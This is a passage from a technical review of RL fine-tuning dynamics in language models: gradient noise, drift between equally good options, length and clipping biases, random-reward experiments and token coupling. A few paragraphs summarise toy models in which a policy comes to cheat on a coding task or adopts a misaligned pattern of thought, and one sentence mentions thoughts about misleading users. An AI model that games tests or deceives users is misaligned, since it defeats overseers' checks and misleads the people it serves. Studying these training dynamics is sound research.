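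Larger groups therefore help mainly because they contain more completions. If the number of completions per update is fixed, moving from groups of eight to groups of 64 lowers the variance on an irrelevant choice by about 11%, but leaves an eighth as many prompts. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) picks the group size that minimises the gradient's error for a given budget. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives how the variance depends on a prompt's success rate and number of completions, and uses the result to decide how many completions each prompt should get.

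The analysis so far applies to a token choice that every completion in the group reaches. Later in the text, completions have usually diverged, and a prefix may occur only once in a group. No other sample then offsets the update to the token drawn there, so the update follows its own completion's result. Each completion still contributes the same variance, so the noise at a choice depends on how many completions reach it, in this group or in later ones.

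### Low-confidence tokens carry most of it

The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when two words are equally likely and 0.0099 when the policy is 99% sure of one. The noise from an irrelevant choice therefore has about 25 times as much variance in the first case as in the second. With more than two alternatives, the mean squared length of the score with respect to the logits is $1-\sum_v\pi(v\mid s)^2$, which also goes to zero as one token's probability approaches 1.

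Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, extended this from the logits to the layers inside the network. They proved that a single token's gradient at any layer lies between two bounds, both proportional to the token's weight times $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is its probability. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and sorted the tokens of each batch into four probability bands. When they updated only the tokens below 0.25, the probabilities in all four bands changed in nearly the same pattern as in a full update. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more in that test than when the update used only those tokens.

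Among tokens with probability above 0.75 and a positive advantage, slightly fewer than half became more probable after the update. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every token in a successful answer becomes more probable. Yang and colleagues count the rest as errors because they think a positive advantage should raise a token's probability. But a token that doesn't affect success has no right direction, and noise from other tokens would produce a roughly even split. They measured ten batches on one type of puzzle, with plain gradient steps.

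They propose two remedies. One multiplies each advantage by a factor that grows with the token's probability, and the other updates the rare tokens before the common ones. On a three-billion-parameter model, these raised GRPO's puzzle performance by 35.9% and 38.5% respectively, and by 46.2% together, so the noise from rare tokens does seem to reduce accuracy. But the reweighting, like Sullivan and Koller's division, makes the weight depend on the token drawn. As a result, after a promising prefix, the more common of two equally good words gains probability on average.

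Restricting updates from rare tokens is also risky. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that doing so for rare tokens with negative advantages spreads out the policy's probabilities and makes training collapse. A related calculation shows why rare tokens have such wide effects. Suppose the policy gives one word a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.05 each, and one of the rare words appears in a successful sample. The update lowers the dominant word's logit by 0.9 units and the other rare word's by only 0.05. After normalisation, the undrawn rare word also becomes more probable.

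Some rare tokens are also worth keeping. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) separates exploratory words such as "wait" and "perhaps" from irrelevant ones such as "cost" and "fine" among tokens with probabilities below 0.1. The exploratory words had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones at every stage of GRPO training, so a low probability cut-off can remove much of the noise while keeping most of the exploratory words.

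### Luck after the token

A baseline can remove only part of the noise. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of a policy gradient into three terms, which come from the states the policy visits, the actions it draws there, and everything that happens afterwards. Only the second term depends on the baseline.

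For the opening word, the prefix is fixed and the first term drops out. Without a baseline, the other two are

$$\frac{p\,q(1-q)}{G}=\underbrace{\frac{p^2\,q(1-q)}{G}}_{\text{which word the policy draws}}+\underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}{G}}_{\text{what happens afterwards}} .$$

At $p=q=0.5$ and $G=8$, both terms equal 0.0078. A perfect baseline removes only the first. The leave-one-out baseline leaves 0.0089 in total, and seven eighths of that is the second term. This term comes from what the policy writes after the word, such as whether it makes a multiplication error and corrects it.

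Tucker and colleagues measured the variance terms on simulated control tasks, including a humanoid robot learning to move. When they used full returns as the learning signal (the counterpart of an outcome reward) and the value of the state as the baseline, most of the variance came from what happened after the action. Even an ideal baseline that also took the action into account would have reduced the variance only a little further. These tasks are very different from language modeling, but when a completion has thousands of tokens still to come, chance can affect the outcome at least as much.

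The main source of noise changes towards the end of a completion. Once the policy has written the correct answer, the outcome is almost certain, yet a closing pleasantry still receives an advantage of about +0.5 on a prompt of medium difficulty, because the group's mean is not the chance of success at that point. A baseline set token by token could remove this noise, but not the noise on the opening word.

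### A random walk in the logits

The noise builds up across updates because each group is sampled from the policy that the previous update produced. Suppose each update uses one group of eight, with a learning rate of $\eta$ on the logits. A push of $X$ on "Okay" comes with a push of $-X$ on "So", which changes the log-odds $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ by $2\eta X$. At $p=q=0.5$ this is a random step with a standard deviation of $0.19\,\eta$.

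With $\eta=0.1$, the log-odds wander by about 0.36 over 360 updates, which moves the probability of "Okay" to roughly 59% or 41%. Over 2,800 updates they wander by about 1, which moves it to 73% or 27%. A word with a real advantage of 2 points gains 0.001 in log-odds per update on average, or 0.36 over 360 updates and 2.8 over 2,800. Longer training favours the signal because the signal grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

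The learning rate does not change where the two cross, but it determines how far chance has moved the policy by then. With $\eta=1$, one of the two words has typically reached a probability of around 0.9 by chance alone after 360 updates. The policy then rarely samples the other word, so evidence about it comes in slowly.

The walk slows down as the probability nears 0 or 1. At a probability of 1%, only 8% of groups of eight contain the rare word. In the other groups, all eight completions open with the same word, so the probability does not change. The variance of each step is 25 times smaller than at 50%. A variant that has drifted to 1% or 99% therefore tends to stay there for a long time.

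Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare the effect with genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a finite population. In their model the fluctuations shrink like $1/\sqrt G$ and vanish as a probability approaches 0 or 1. The comparison is good but not exact, because a gene that no animal carries is permanently lost, whereas a softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. The random steps in the log-odds also still average zero, so a rare variant can come back, although that may take longer than any training run lasts.

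*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a different model, the Pólya urn. Someone draws balls from an urn, notes their colours, and adds more balls of the colours drawn. Even if two correct solutions start out equally likely, eight correct completions split evenly between them only 27% of the time, and any imbalance carries over into the next draw. However, the expected share of each colour never changes, so the urn models chance imbalances that persist, with no average tendency to favour whichever colour is ahead.

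How much this noise affects a real model depends on how many prompts share the same choice. For example, every response in a batch of 360 prompts has to open with some word. If the network treats the choice between "Okay" and "So" as the same across prompts, a single update averages the noise over all 360 groups. The noise in a habit that appears in only a few prompts is averaged over only those few groups. Random drift should therefore be weakest for general habits of style or reasoning and strongest for quirks tied to rare situations.

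One large developer assumes that drift is negligible when it forecasts how behaviours change during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict these changes from how common each behaviour is after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and how much advantage its completions earn. Behaviours with no advantage are predicted to stay "frozen at their SFT prevalence". A comparison of predicted and realised reward gains across 318 training runs supports the forecasts for behaviours under selection, but it does not directly test whether the prevalence of neutral behaviours stays the same.

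The optimiser can change the size of the random walk. Most developers use Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If a parameter receives only noise and larger groups halve that noise, the numerator and denominator both halve, so the parameter wanders as far as before. A real signal would still stand out sooner, because it would make up more of the gradient. Adam would also undo some of the slowing near 0 and 1, because it enlarges small gradients. Real parameters affect many tokens, however, so the noise from one irrelevant word is usually a small part of what Adam rescales.

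*Small steps no more* (2025) discusses two other methods that rescale gradients, normalised and natural policy gradients, which take larger steps than the plain gradient where it is small. With sampled actions and a constant learning rate, these methods have a real chance of settling permanently on one action, possibly a bad one, before they have tried the others enough.

### The more common of two good options gains faster

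So far the two variants have been the only options at their prefix. The result is different if they compete in the same decision with a third option that is worse. Suppose the policy can begin 17 × 24 by splitting 24 into 20 + 4, by rounding it up to 25, or by guessing. The first two always succeed and the guess always fails. The policy splits with probability 0.3, rounds with probability 0.1 and guesses with probability 0.6, so $V=0.4$. The expected pushes on the three logits are

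$$0.3\times(1-0.4)=0.18,\qquad 0.1\times(1-0.4)=0.06,\qquad 0.6\times(0-0.4)=-0.24 .$$

Splitting and rounding have the same advantage, but the policy draws splitting three times as often, so splitting gets three times the push. Equal pushes would have kept the ratio of their probabilities at 3 to 1, but after one step with a learning rate of 1, it is 3.4 to 1.

This effect is present in the expected update, and larger groups do not remove it. In the limit of small steps, the whole path can be solved exactly because $e^{-z_2}-e^{-z_1}$ stays constant as the logits of the two good options, $z_1$ and $z_2$, change.

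| Success rate | Splitting | Rounding | Guessing | Ratio of splitting to rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 73% | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 24 |

Rounding never fails, yet it has gained nothing by the time the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and it then declines. GRPO follows the same path at a different speed because its normalisation multiplies all pushes on a prompt by the same factor.

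None of this contradicts the zero average for irrelevant tokens. Splitting and rounding are both better than the policy's average at that prefix, so neither is irrelevant there. "Okay" and "So" differ in that their prefix offers nothing worse from which they could both gain. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, gives a formula that covers both cases. For two options with equal rewards and probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the difference between their logits has

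$$\text{drift}=\eta\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)\,R,\qquad \text{noise}=\eta\sqrt{\pi_1+\pi_2-(\pi_1-\pi_2)^2},$$

where $R$ is how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best option's. If every option is equally good, $R$ is zero and only noise remains. With a worse option present, the drift favours the more common of the two good ones, and it fades as the policy learns to avoid the bad one. The noise term assumes continuous time, noisy rewards and no baseline, so its size does not carry over to GRPO.

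In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published toy models of this effect. With the exact gradient and two equally good options beside a worse one, whichever good option started out more common came to dominate, and Geodesic proved that the ratio of the more common good option to the less common one always rises. Geodesic then simulated RLOO with sampled groups, starting the two good options at equal probability. The exact gradient would have kept them equal, but in the simulations chance made one more common in the early updates and later updates widened the gap, so different runs ended with different mixtures. The final policies varied less with larger groups, a lower learning rate and more steps, but the simulations changed all three together, so they don't show how much each one contributed.

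A higher starting probability can outweigh a lower reward for a while. Geodesic modelled a policy that can do a coding task faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time, or cheat, which always passes. If the starting probabilities are 0.3 for the faithful attempt, 0.1 for the cheat and 0.6 for failure, the first push is 0.138 towards the faithful attempt and 0.066 towards the cheat. Under the exact gradient, the policy still ends up cheating.

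Theoretical work on reasoning strategies reaches similar conclusions. For a simplified GRPO without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that a policy with several equally good options and one bad one ends up using a single good option. It also proves, but only for REINFORCE, that the good options keep their original proportions when the penalty is included. Rad and colleagues find that the correct approach with the highest initial probability comes to dominate, while the probabilities of the incorrect approaches even out as they shrink. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same feedback for GRPO and two of its variants, and adds that probability moves faster between strategies than within one. *G²RPO* counters the effect by giving extra credit to correct approaches that the policy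 underuses.

Lattimore shows how chance and feedback can combine badly when two options are nearly tied for best and many others are much worse. The probabilities of the two good options should rise together as those of the bad ones fall. But unless the learning rate is tiny (on the order of the square of the gap between the two), the policy comes to favor one of them more or less at random, and the other becomes so rare that recovery takes extremely long. Simulations with only three options suggest that this failure requires many bad alternatives.

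These models treat an entire strategy as one option with its own logit. A language model writes one token at a time, and the order of its decisions matters. Suppose the policy first decides whether to calculate or guess, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and chooses between splitting and rounding, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, only if it calculates. Splitting, rounding and guessing again have overall probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. But at the second decision both options always succeed, so the average update to their logits is zero. When the success rate reaches 90%, splitting has a probability of 0.675 and rounding 0.225, so their ratio is still 3 to 1.

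The same distinction applies to motives. Geodesic also modelled a policy with three patterns of thought, one that fails at the task and two that succeed equally often, one aligned and one misaligned. Whichever successful pattern was more common at the start came to dominate. The runs were indistinguishable on the training task but behaved differently elsewhere. This result depends on treating the three patterns as options in one decision. If a model instead decides how to solve a task and separately decides whether to add a remark about misleading its user, the remark gets no such advantage from being common. Geodesic presents its models as intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

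The feedback can still arise when the decisions are separate. Suppose the policy picks a tone before solving the problem, and both tones initially lead to success equally often. The policy gets more training in the more common tone. If what it learns there does not transfer to the other tone, its success rate improves faster in the common one. The common tone then predicts success and receives credit, even though it gave no advantage at the start. This effect should be weaker the more parameters the two tones share.

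## Where training in practice is biased, and what random rewards show

The average update to an irrelevant token is zero when the policy trains on fresh samples with a plain gradient step. In practice, GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation and the completion's length, takes several steps on one batch, and clips some updates. Each of these adds a bias only if, at a given prefix, it makes a token's weight depend on which token the policy drew.

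### Division by standard deviation and by length

Dividing by the standard deviation adds no such dependence and only changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) restates the result that, for large groups and apart from clipping, GRPO is RLOO maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of each prompt's success rate $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves once in a hundred attempts. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore count for more, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

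Dividing by length is less harmless. Suppose a correct completion of 100 tokens and an incorrect one of 200 tokens begin with the same words, and their advantages are +1 and −1. Without the division, the updates to the shared words cancel. With the division, each shared word keeps a weight of 1/100 − 1/200 = +0.005. This surplus does no harm on average if the choice of word affects neither success nor length, because any other word there would have received the same surplus.

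The cancellation fails for words that change the length. Suppose the policy solves a prompt half the time whether it next writes "So" or "Hmm", with advantages of +1 and −1, and its correct completions have 100 tokens either way. Failures also have 100 tokens after "So", but after "Hmm" they ramble on for 400. The average weight is then zero after "So" and

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac1{100}-\tfrac12\times\tfrac1{400}=+0.00375$$

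after "Hmm". Training makes "Hmm" more likely although it never helps, because the penalty for its failures is spread thinly over many tokens. If every completion had 100 tokens, a word would have to raise the chance of success by about 19 percentage points to get the same push. Larger groups don't remove this error, so it is spurious reinforcement by bias.

Liu and colleagues note that dividing by response length favours short completions among the correct ones and long completions among the incorrect ones. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes it equivalent to RLOO up to a constant factor. They also inspected five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this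 over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division only rescales the loss.

The researchers tested the correction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5, a family of open models made by Alibaba, on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, completions kept growing after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter. The experiment removed both divisions at once, but only division by length makes training favor long wrong answers. Many researchers had taken the growing answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as a sign of deeper reasoning, but part of that growth may come from this bias.

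### Clipping and truncated ratios

Sampling is slow, so developers usually make several updates from one batch of completions. After the first update, the current policy differs from the one that wrote the batch. To correct for this, GRPO multiplies each token's update by the ratio $\rho$ of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

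where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. The gradient is zero when $A$ is positive and $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, or when $A$ is negative and $\rho$ is below 0.8.

If an irrelevant token's probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.025 since sampling, then $\rho=1.25$, and clipping stops correct completions from raising it further, while incorrect ones still lower it. The token's average weight is therefore negative, while the average weight of an alternative token inside the clipping limits is unaffected. The cancellation fails because the weight now depends on the token's own ratio. With a single update per batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

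Ratios can differ from 1 even before the first update, because large systems sample with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Developers therefore often cap the ratio at a maximum, a practice called truncation. Han and Hu show why subtracting the group's mean reward is no longer enough when the cap applies to each token separately.

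The ratio-weighted scores at any prefix still average zero without a cap, but a cap changes their average to a nonzero vector $\bar s$ that varies from prefix to prefix. Completions pass through different prefixes, so the total of these vectors differs between completions, and the expected update gains an extra term, the covariance between the reward and that total. Capping a single ratio for the whole completion avoids this problem because the average score is then the same vector for every completion to the prompt, and advantages that sum to zero cancel it.

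For example, suppose an irrelevant word has probability 0.02 in the sampling program and 0.05 in the training program, an exaggerated mismatch, and the cap is 2. The cap reduces the word's ratio from 2.5 to 2, which changes the average score on its logit from zero to −0.0095. The logit then loses about 0.003 per draw on average after a promising prefix, where completions have an average advantage of +0.3, and gains as much after an unpromising one, where the average is −0.3. Han and Hu recommend score centering, which subtracts the average score $\bar s$ at every position. This is feasible because $\bar s$ is a sum over the vocabulary, whereas the same average for whole completions would require a sum over all possible texts.

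### Random rewards as a test

If a coin toss decides each reward, no token affects the reward. A change in the model that recurs across training runs then points to a bias in the algorithm, whereas a change in a single run may be noise.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, included this test in a comparison of five rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with GRPO on groups of 16 completions, and changed only the reward rule. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

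| Reward | A completion earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer is the most common of 64 sampled before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | its answer matches a label that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Wrong labels can still carry information, because many of them are close to the right answer. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, explains that only the random reward gives advantages that don't depend on what the model writes. With that reward, only the probability ratio could give training a direction.

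Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a random reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, at which only about one group in 63 contains any reward. When no completion ever earned a reward, nothing changed. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and rewards based on the true answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, rewards not based on the true answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards based on them had a clear advantage.

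Other models responded differently. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained from random rewards only after 100 steps, and by just 4.9 points on AMC, another competition benchmark. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly gained from all the non-random rewards. Four Llama models from Meta and two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly stayed about the same or got worse with spurious rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to a behavior they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program and then predicts its output without being able to run the program. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any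 training, so the switch to code could account for much of the gain.

The same habit would not help the other models. OLMo2-7B writes no code, and a fine-tuned version writes code in 98% of answers but does worse with code. Forcing Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to start with Python cut its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. On this account, random rewards amplify whatever a model already does most, and accuracy rises only if that behavior works.

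### How clipping can favour common tokens

Shao and colleagues derive the amplification from clipping. Random advantages average zero, so their positive and negative parts have the same average size, $\mu$. Inside the limits, the two parts cancel. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the positive updates and leaves the negative ones, and below the lower limit it does the reverse. The average update from a sampled token is therefore

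$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon,\\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

This pulls every token, common or rare, back towards its probability at sampling. The preference for common tokens arises because their limits are wider. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper limit at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. When noise changes both probabilities, clipping therefore soon stops the rare token from rising, but not the common one. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so the effect can accumulate.

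The lower limit works the other way, because it stops the probabilities of rare tokens from falling. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the two limits' effects on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the alternatives. The upper limit lowers entropy, while the lower limit raises it. The net effect depends on the probabilities a model has learned. In a Qwen2.5 model with random weights, which has no strongly favored tokens to amplify, entropy stayed almost constant through 30 passes over the training data, even with limits of 0.98 and 1.02.

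Oertell, Zhan and colleagues isolated the bias in a non-language problem, a choice between two options with the same expected reward. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, and REINFORCE did not. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, which fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward. Accuracy changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. The language-model result therefore mainly shows instability, rather than the consistent drift seen in the two-option problem, since a bias towards one useful habit should have raised accuracy with both seeds.

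Shao and colleagues measured the average probability of the sampled tokens during training on random rewards. It rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell steadily in clipped runs and rose in unclipped ones. Noise from the random rewards can also change entropy by itself. For a policy with two options, they prove that small unclipped updates on random rewards lower entropy on average if the more common option has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it otherwise. But both sets of runs contained this noise, so the difference between them is good evidence that clipping concentrates the policy on outputs that were already likely.

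### Whether clipping explains the gain in accuracy

It is much less certain that this concentration produced the 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues removed clipping by deleting it from the code, enlarging each update to cover the whole batch, or shrinking the batch to the size of one update. In the main comparison, only the clipped run showed a lasting rise in code reasoning and accuracy over 650 steps.

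Further random seeds made this result less clear, because some runs with clipping deleted from the code also reached high accuracy. The runs with altered batch sizes stayed within a steady range, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to drift. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in June 2025, then gave clipping bias as the explanation in their revised abstract of February 2026.

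Chen and colleagues dispute this. They used the same learning rate, group size and clipping limits, and repeated the training several times. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping cannot provide a useful learning signal.

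The repeated runs are stronger evidence than the calculation, because the calculation only compares typical sizes for one completion. With random rewards, the unclipped update is noise, which partly cancels over many completions. At a ratio of 17 to 1, a correction that always pointed the same way would grow as large as the accumulated noise after about 300 completions (17 squared), fewer than a single batch contains. A small bias can therefore matter, even if this one does not explain the scores.

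Their own explanation is that strong models benefit from random rewards. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping. Training became unstable around step 150. The model also improved in a run with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress on harder training problems. These results are evidence against the idea that only Qwen's code habit can produce such gains.

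However, the theory behind this explanation can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. Chen and colleagues calculate how much less credit correct completions receive from random rewards than from true rewards. If $n$ of $G$ completions are correct, the average loss is $n(G-n)/G$, which becomes small when nearly all are correct. But this loss equals the total credit that true rewards would have given the correct completions, so random rewards leave them with zero credit on average, whether the model is strong or weak.

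Another explanation is that Qwen memorised the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve answers it saw in pretraining, and finds no meaningful gain on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. This explanation still relies on a bias in GRPO towards what the model already favours, but identifies that as recalling answers rather than using code. The review considers the dispute open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

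Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the starting score. They examined seven prominent papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores before training than official or standardised evaluations do. Training may therefore have only taught the model to cope with the evaluation's format. Liu and colleagues found that, without further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 0% and 69.0% on MATH-500 depending on the template around the question, and did best with no template. Shao and colleagues' model reached 70.8% after training with random rewards, only slightly above 69.0%, though the two evaluations were not identical.

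This objection undermines the claim that random rewards improve reasoning, but it matters less for the question of bias. A model that learns a format or a strategy from random rewards has still changed in a way that the rewards didn't favor, and the rise in code reasoning doesn't depend on the starting accuracy.

### From random rewards to real ones

Random rewards can reveal the bias from clipping, because clipping treats positive and negative updates to the same token differently, but they can't reveal the bias from dividing by length. If the reward is a coin flip, the positive and negative advantages of long completions after "Hmm" balance out, so their average weight is zero at any length. Han and Hu's extra term also disappears, because a random reward has no covariance with anything in the text. An algorithm could therefore show no drift under random rewards and still learn to write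 needlessly long completions under real ones.

The clipping bias also differs from the one the common claim predicts, because it depends on how probable a token already is at its prefix, not on whether the token appears in successful completions. A useless phrase that the policy writes 90% of the time could become nearly universal. A thought about misleading the user that comes up 2% of the time would reach the upper clipping limit early, as would a rare but useful idea.

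A real reward can overcome this bias. When Shao and colleagues trained on true answers, code reasoning at first rose sharply, as it did with most of the other rewards, but then declined as the model became better at solving problems in ordinary language. A real reward doesn't correct an irrelevant habit in this way, because the reward is the same with or without the habit. It is hard to infer from runs with random rewards how much such a habit would gain over a long run on real rewards, because a consistent reward can move probabilities further between samples, which makes clipping more frequent. Chen and colleagues put the usual share of clipped tokens in GRPO training below 1%, compared with at most 0.2% in their runs with random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

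## Measurements of which tokens rise and fall in one update

Cheng and colleagues directly measured how tokens' log-probabilities change when the reward carries information, which experiments with random rewards can't show. They trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems using GRPO with eight completions per prompt, and recorded the log-probability of every sampled token just before and just after an update. They computed both values with the training program, so small differences between it and the sampling program could not affect the comparison. A token counted as boosted if its log-probability rose by more than one millionth, and as suppressed if it fell by more than that.

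Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their completion's advantage. Correct and incorrect completions had almost the same shares of boosted and suppressed tokens, and the changes were similar in size. Cheng and colleagues call this token flipping. They found it in all three models, and it largely disappeared when they trained on correct completions only.

This agrees with what Yang and colleagues saw among high-probability tokens on logic puzzles. Which tokens rise depends on how tokens affect each other.

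### A token's own push and the pushes from other tokens

Let $g_j$ be the score of token $j$ and $A_j$ its advantage. One gradient step on a batch of $N$ tokens moves the parameters by $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k A_k g_k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in a token's log-probability is the inner product of its own score with that movement:

$$\Delta\log\pi_j\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2+\sum_{k\neq j}A_k\,\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\Big).$$

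The first term always has the sign of the token's own advantage. The second sums the advantages of all other tokens in the batch, each multiplied by $\langle g_j,g_k\rangle$, the coupling between the two tokens. If the second term has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude, the token flips, meaning its probability moves against the sign of its own advantage. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) had already derived a similar sum over training samples.

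Computing these inner products over billions of parameters is expensive, so Cheng and colleagues use only the network's last layer. They took this approximation from *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), a study of how training can make correct completions less likely. The last layer multiplies a hidden state $h$, a vector that the network computes from the prefix, by a matrix to get the logits. Coupling then splits into two factors:

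$$\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\approx\langle h_j,h_k\rangle\;\langle e_j-\pi_j,\;e_k-\pi_k\rangle .$$

Here $\pi_j$ lists the probabilities of all tokens at $j$'s prefix, and $e_j$ is 1 for the token that the policy drew and 0 for the rest. The first factor measures how similar the network's representations of the two prefixes are. It was positive for most pairs and larger when the two tokens were identical.

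For identical tokens, Cheng and colleagues write the second factor as $(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k)$, where each $\pi$ is the probability of the drawn token. The factor is 0.81 if the policy gave the token a probability of 0.1 both times, and 0.01 if it gave 0.9 both times. For two unrelated words it is close to zero, because each word is unlikely after the other's prefix. Strong coupling therefore occurs mainly between identical tokens to which the policy gave low probability.

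Direct competitors are an exception. Suppose "Okay" and "So" each have a probability of 0.5. The exact second factor is +0.5 for two draws of the same word and −0.5 for one draw of each. The simplified product gives only 0.25 for the same word because it leaves out the overlap between the two distributions on other words. Such pairs are a tiny fraction of the pairs in a batch, but they matter most for irrelevant choices, where a draw of "So" has to cancel a draw of "Okay".

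The approximation is rough. Updating only the last layer moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as a full update, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested the predicted pattern on full updates. They removed selected tokens from the loss, repeated the update, and checked whether another token ended up less probable than it had after the original update. If it did, the removed tokens had been raising its probability. Random tokens raised it in 50% of cases, identical, low-confidence tokens in 75%, and tokens that met only one of those two conditions in 66% or 43%.

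This is good evidence that coupling is real and has roughly the predicted structure. It is weaker evidence of the size of the effect in ordinary training, because Cheng and colleagues used plain gradient steps instead of Adam, whose first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's entries. The 75% rate also reflects the signs of the removed tokens' advantages as well as the strength of the coupling, because a coupled token raises its twin only if its own advantage is positive.

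### Exact cancellation at one prefix, partial cancellation across prefixes

Cheng and colleagues derive the cancellation hypothesis from coupling. Under this hypothesis, opposing updates to tokens that successful and failed completions share cancel out, while tokens more specific to successes stay reinforced. A single reward per completion would therefore produce implicit token-level credit.

Cancellation is exact for completions that share a prefix, as in Sullivan and Koller's theorem. But most tokens in a long completion follow a prefix that occurs nowhere else in the batch. Their scores are similar but not identical to those of the same token elsewhere, so they cancel only partially.

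Suppose that a word occurs $n$ times in successes with advantage +1 and $n$ times in failures with advantage −1. All scores have the same length, and the coupling between any two occurrences is a fraction $\kappa$ of a score's squared length. The change in one of the successful occurrences is then proportional to

$$1+(n-1)\kappa-n\kappa=1-\kappa .$$

At a shared prefix, $\kappa$ is 1 and the change is zero. When $\kappa=0.3$, 70% of the token's own push remains, however often the word occurs in both correct and incorrect samples. Balanced occurrences therefore weaken the reinforcement but can't turn a rise into a fall.

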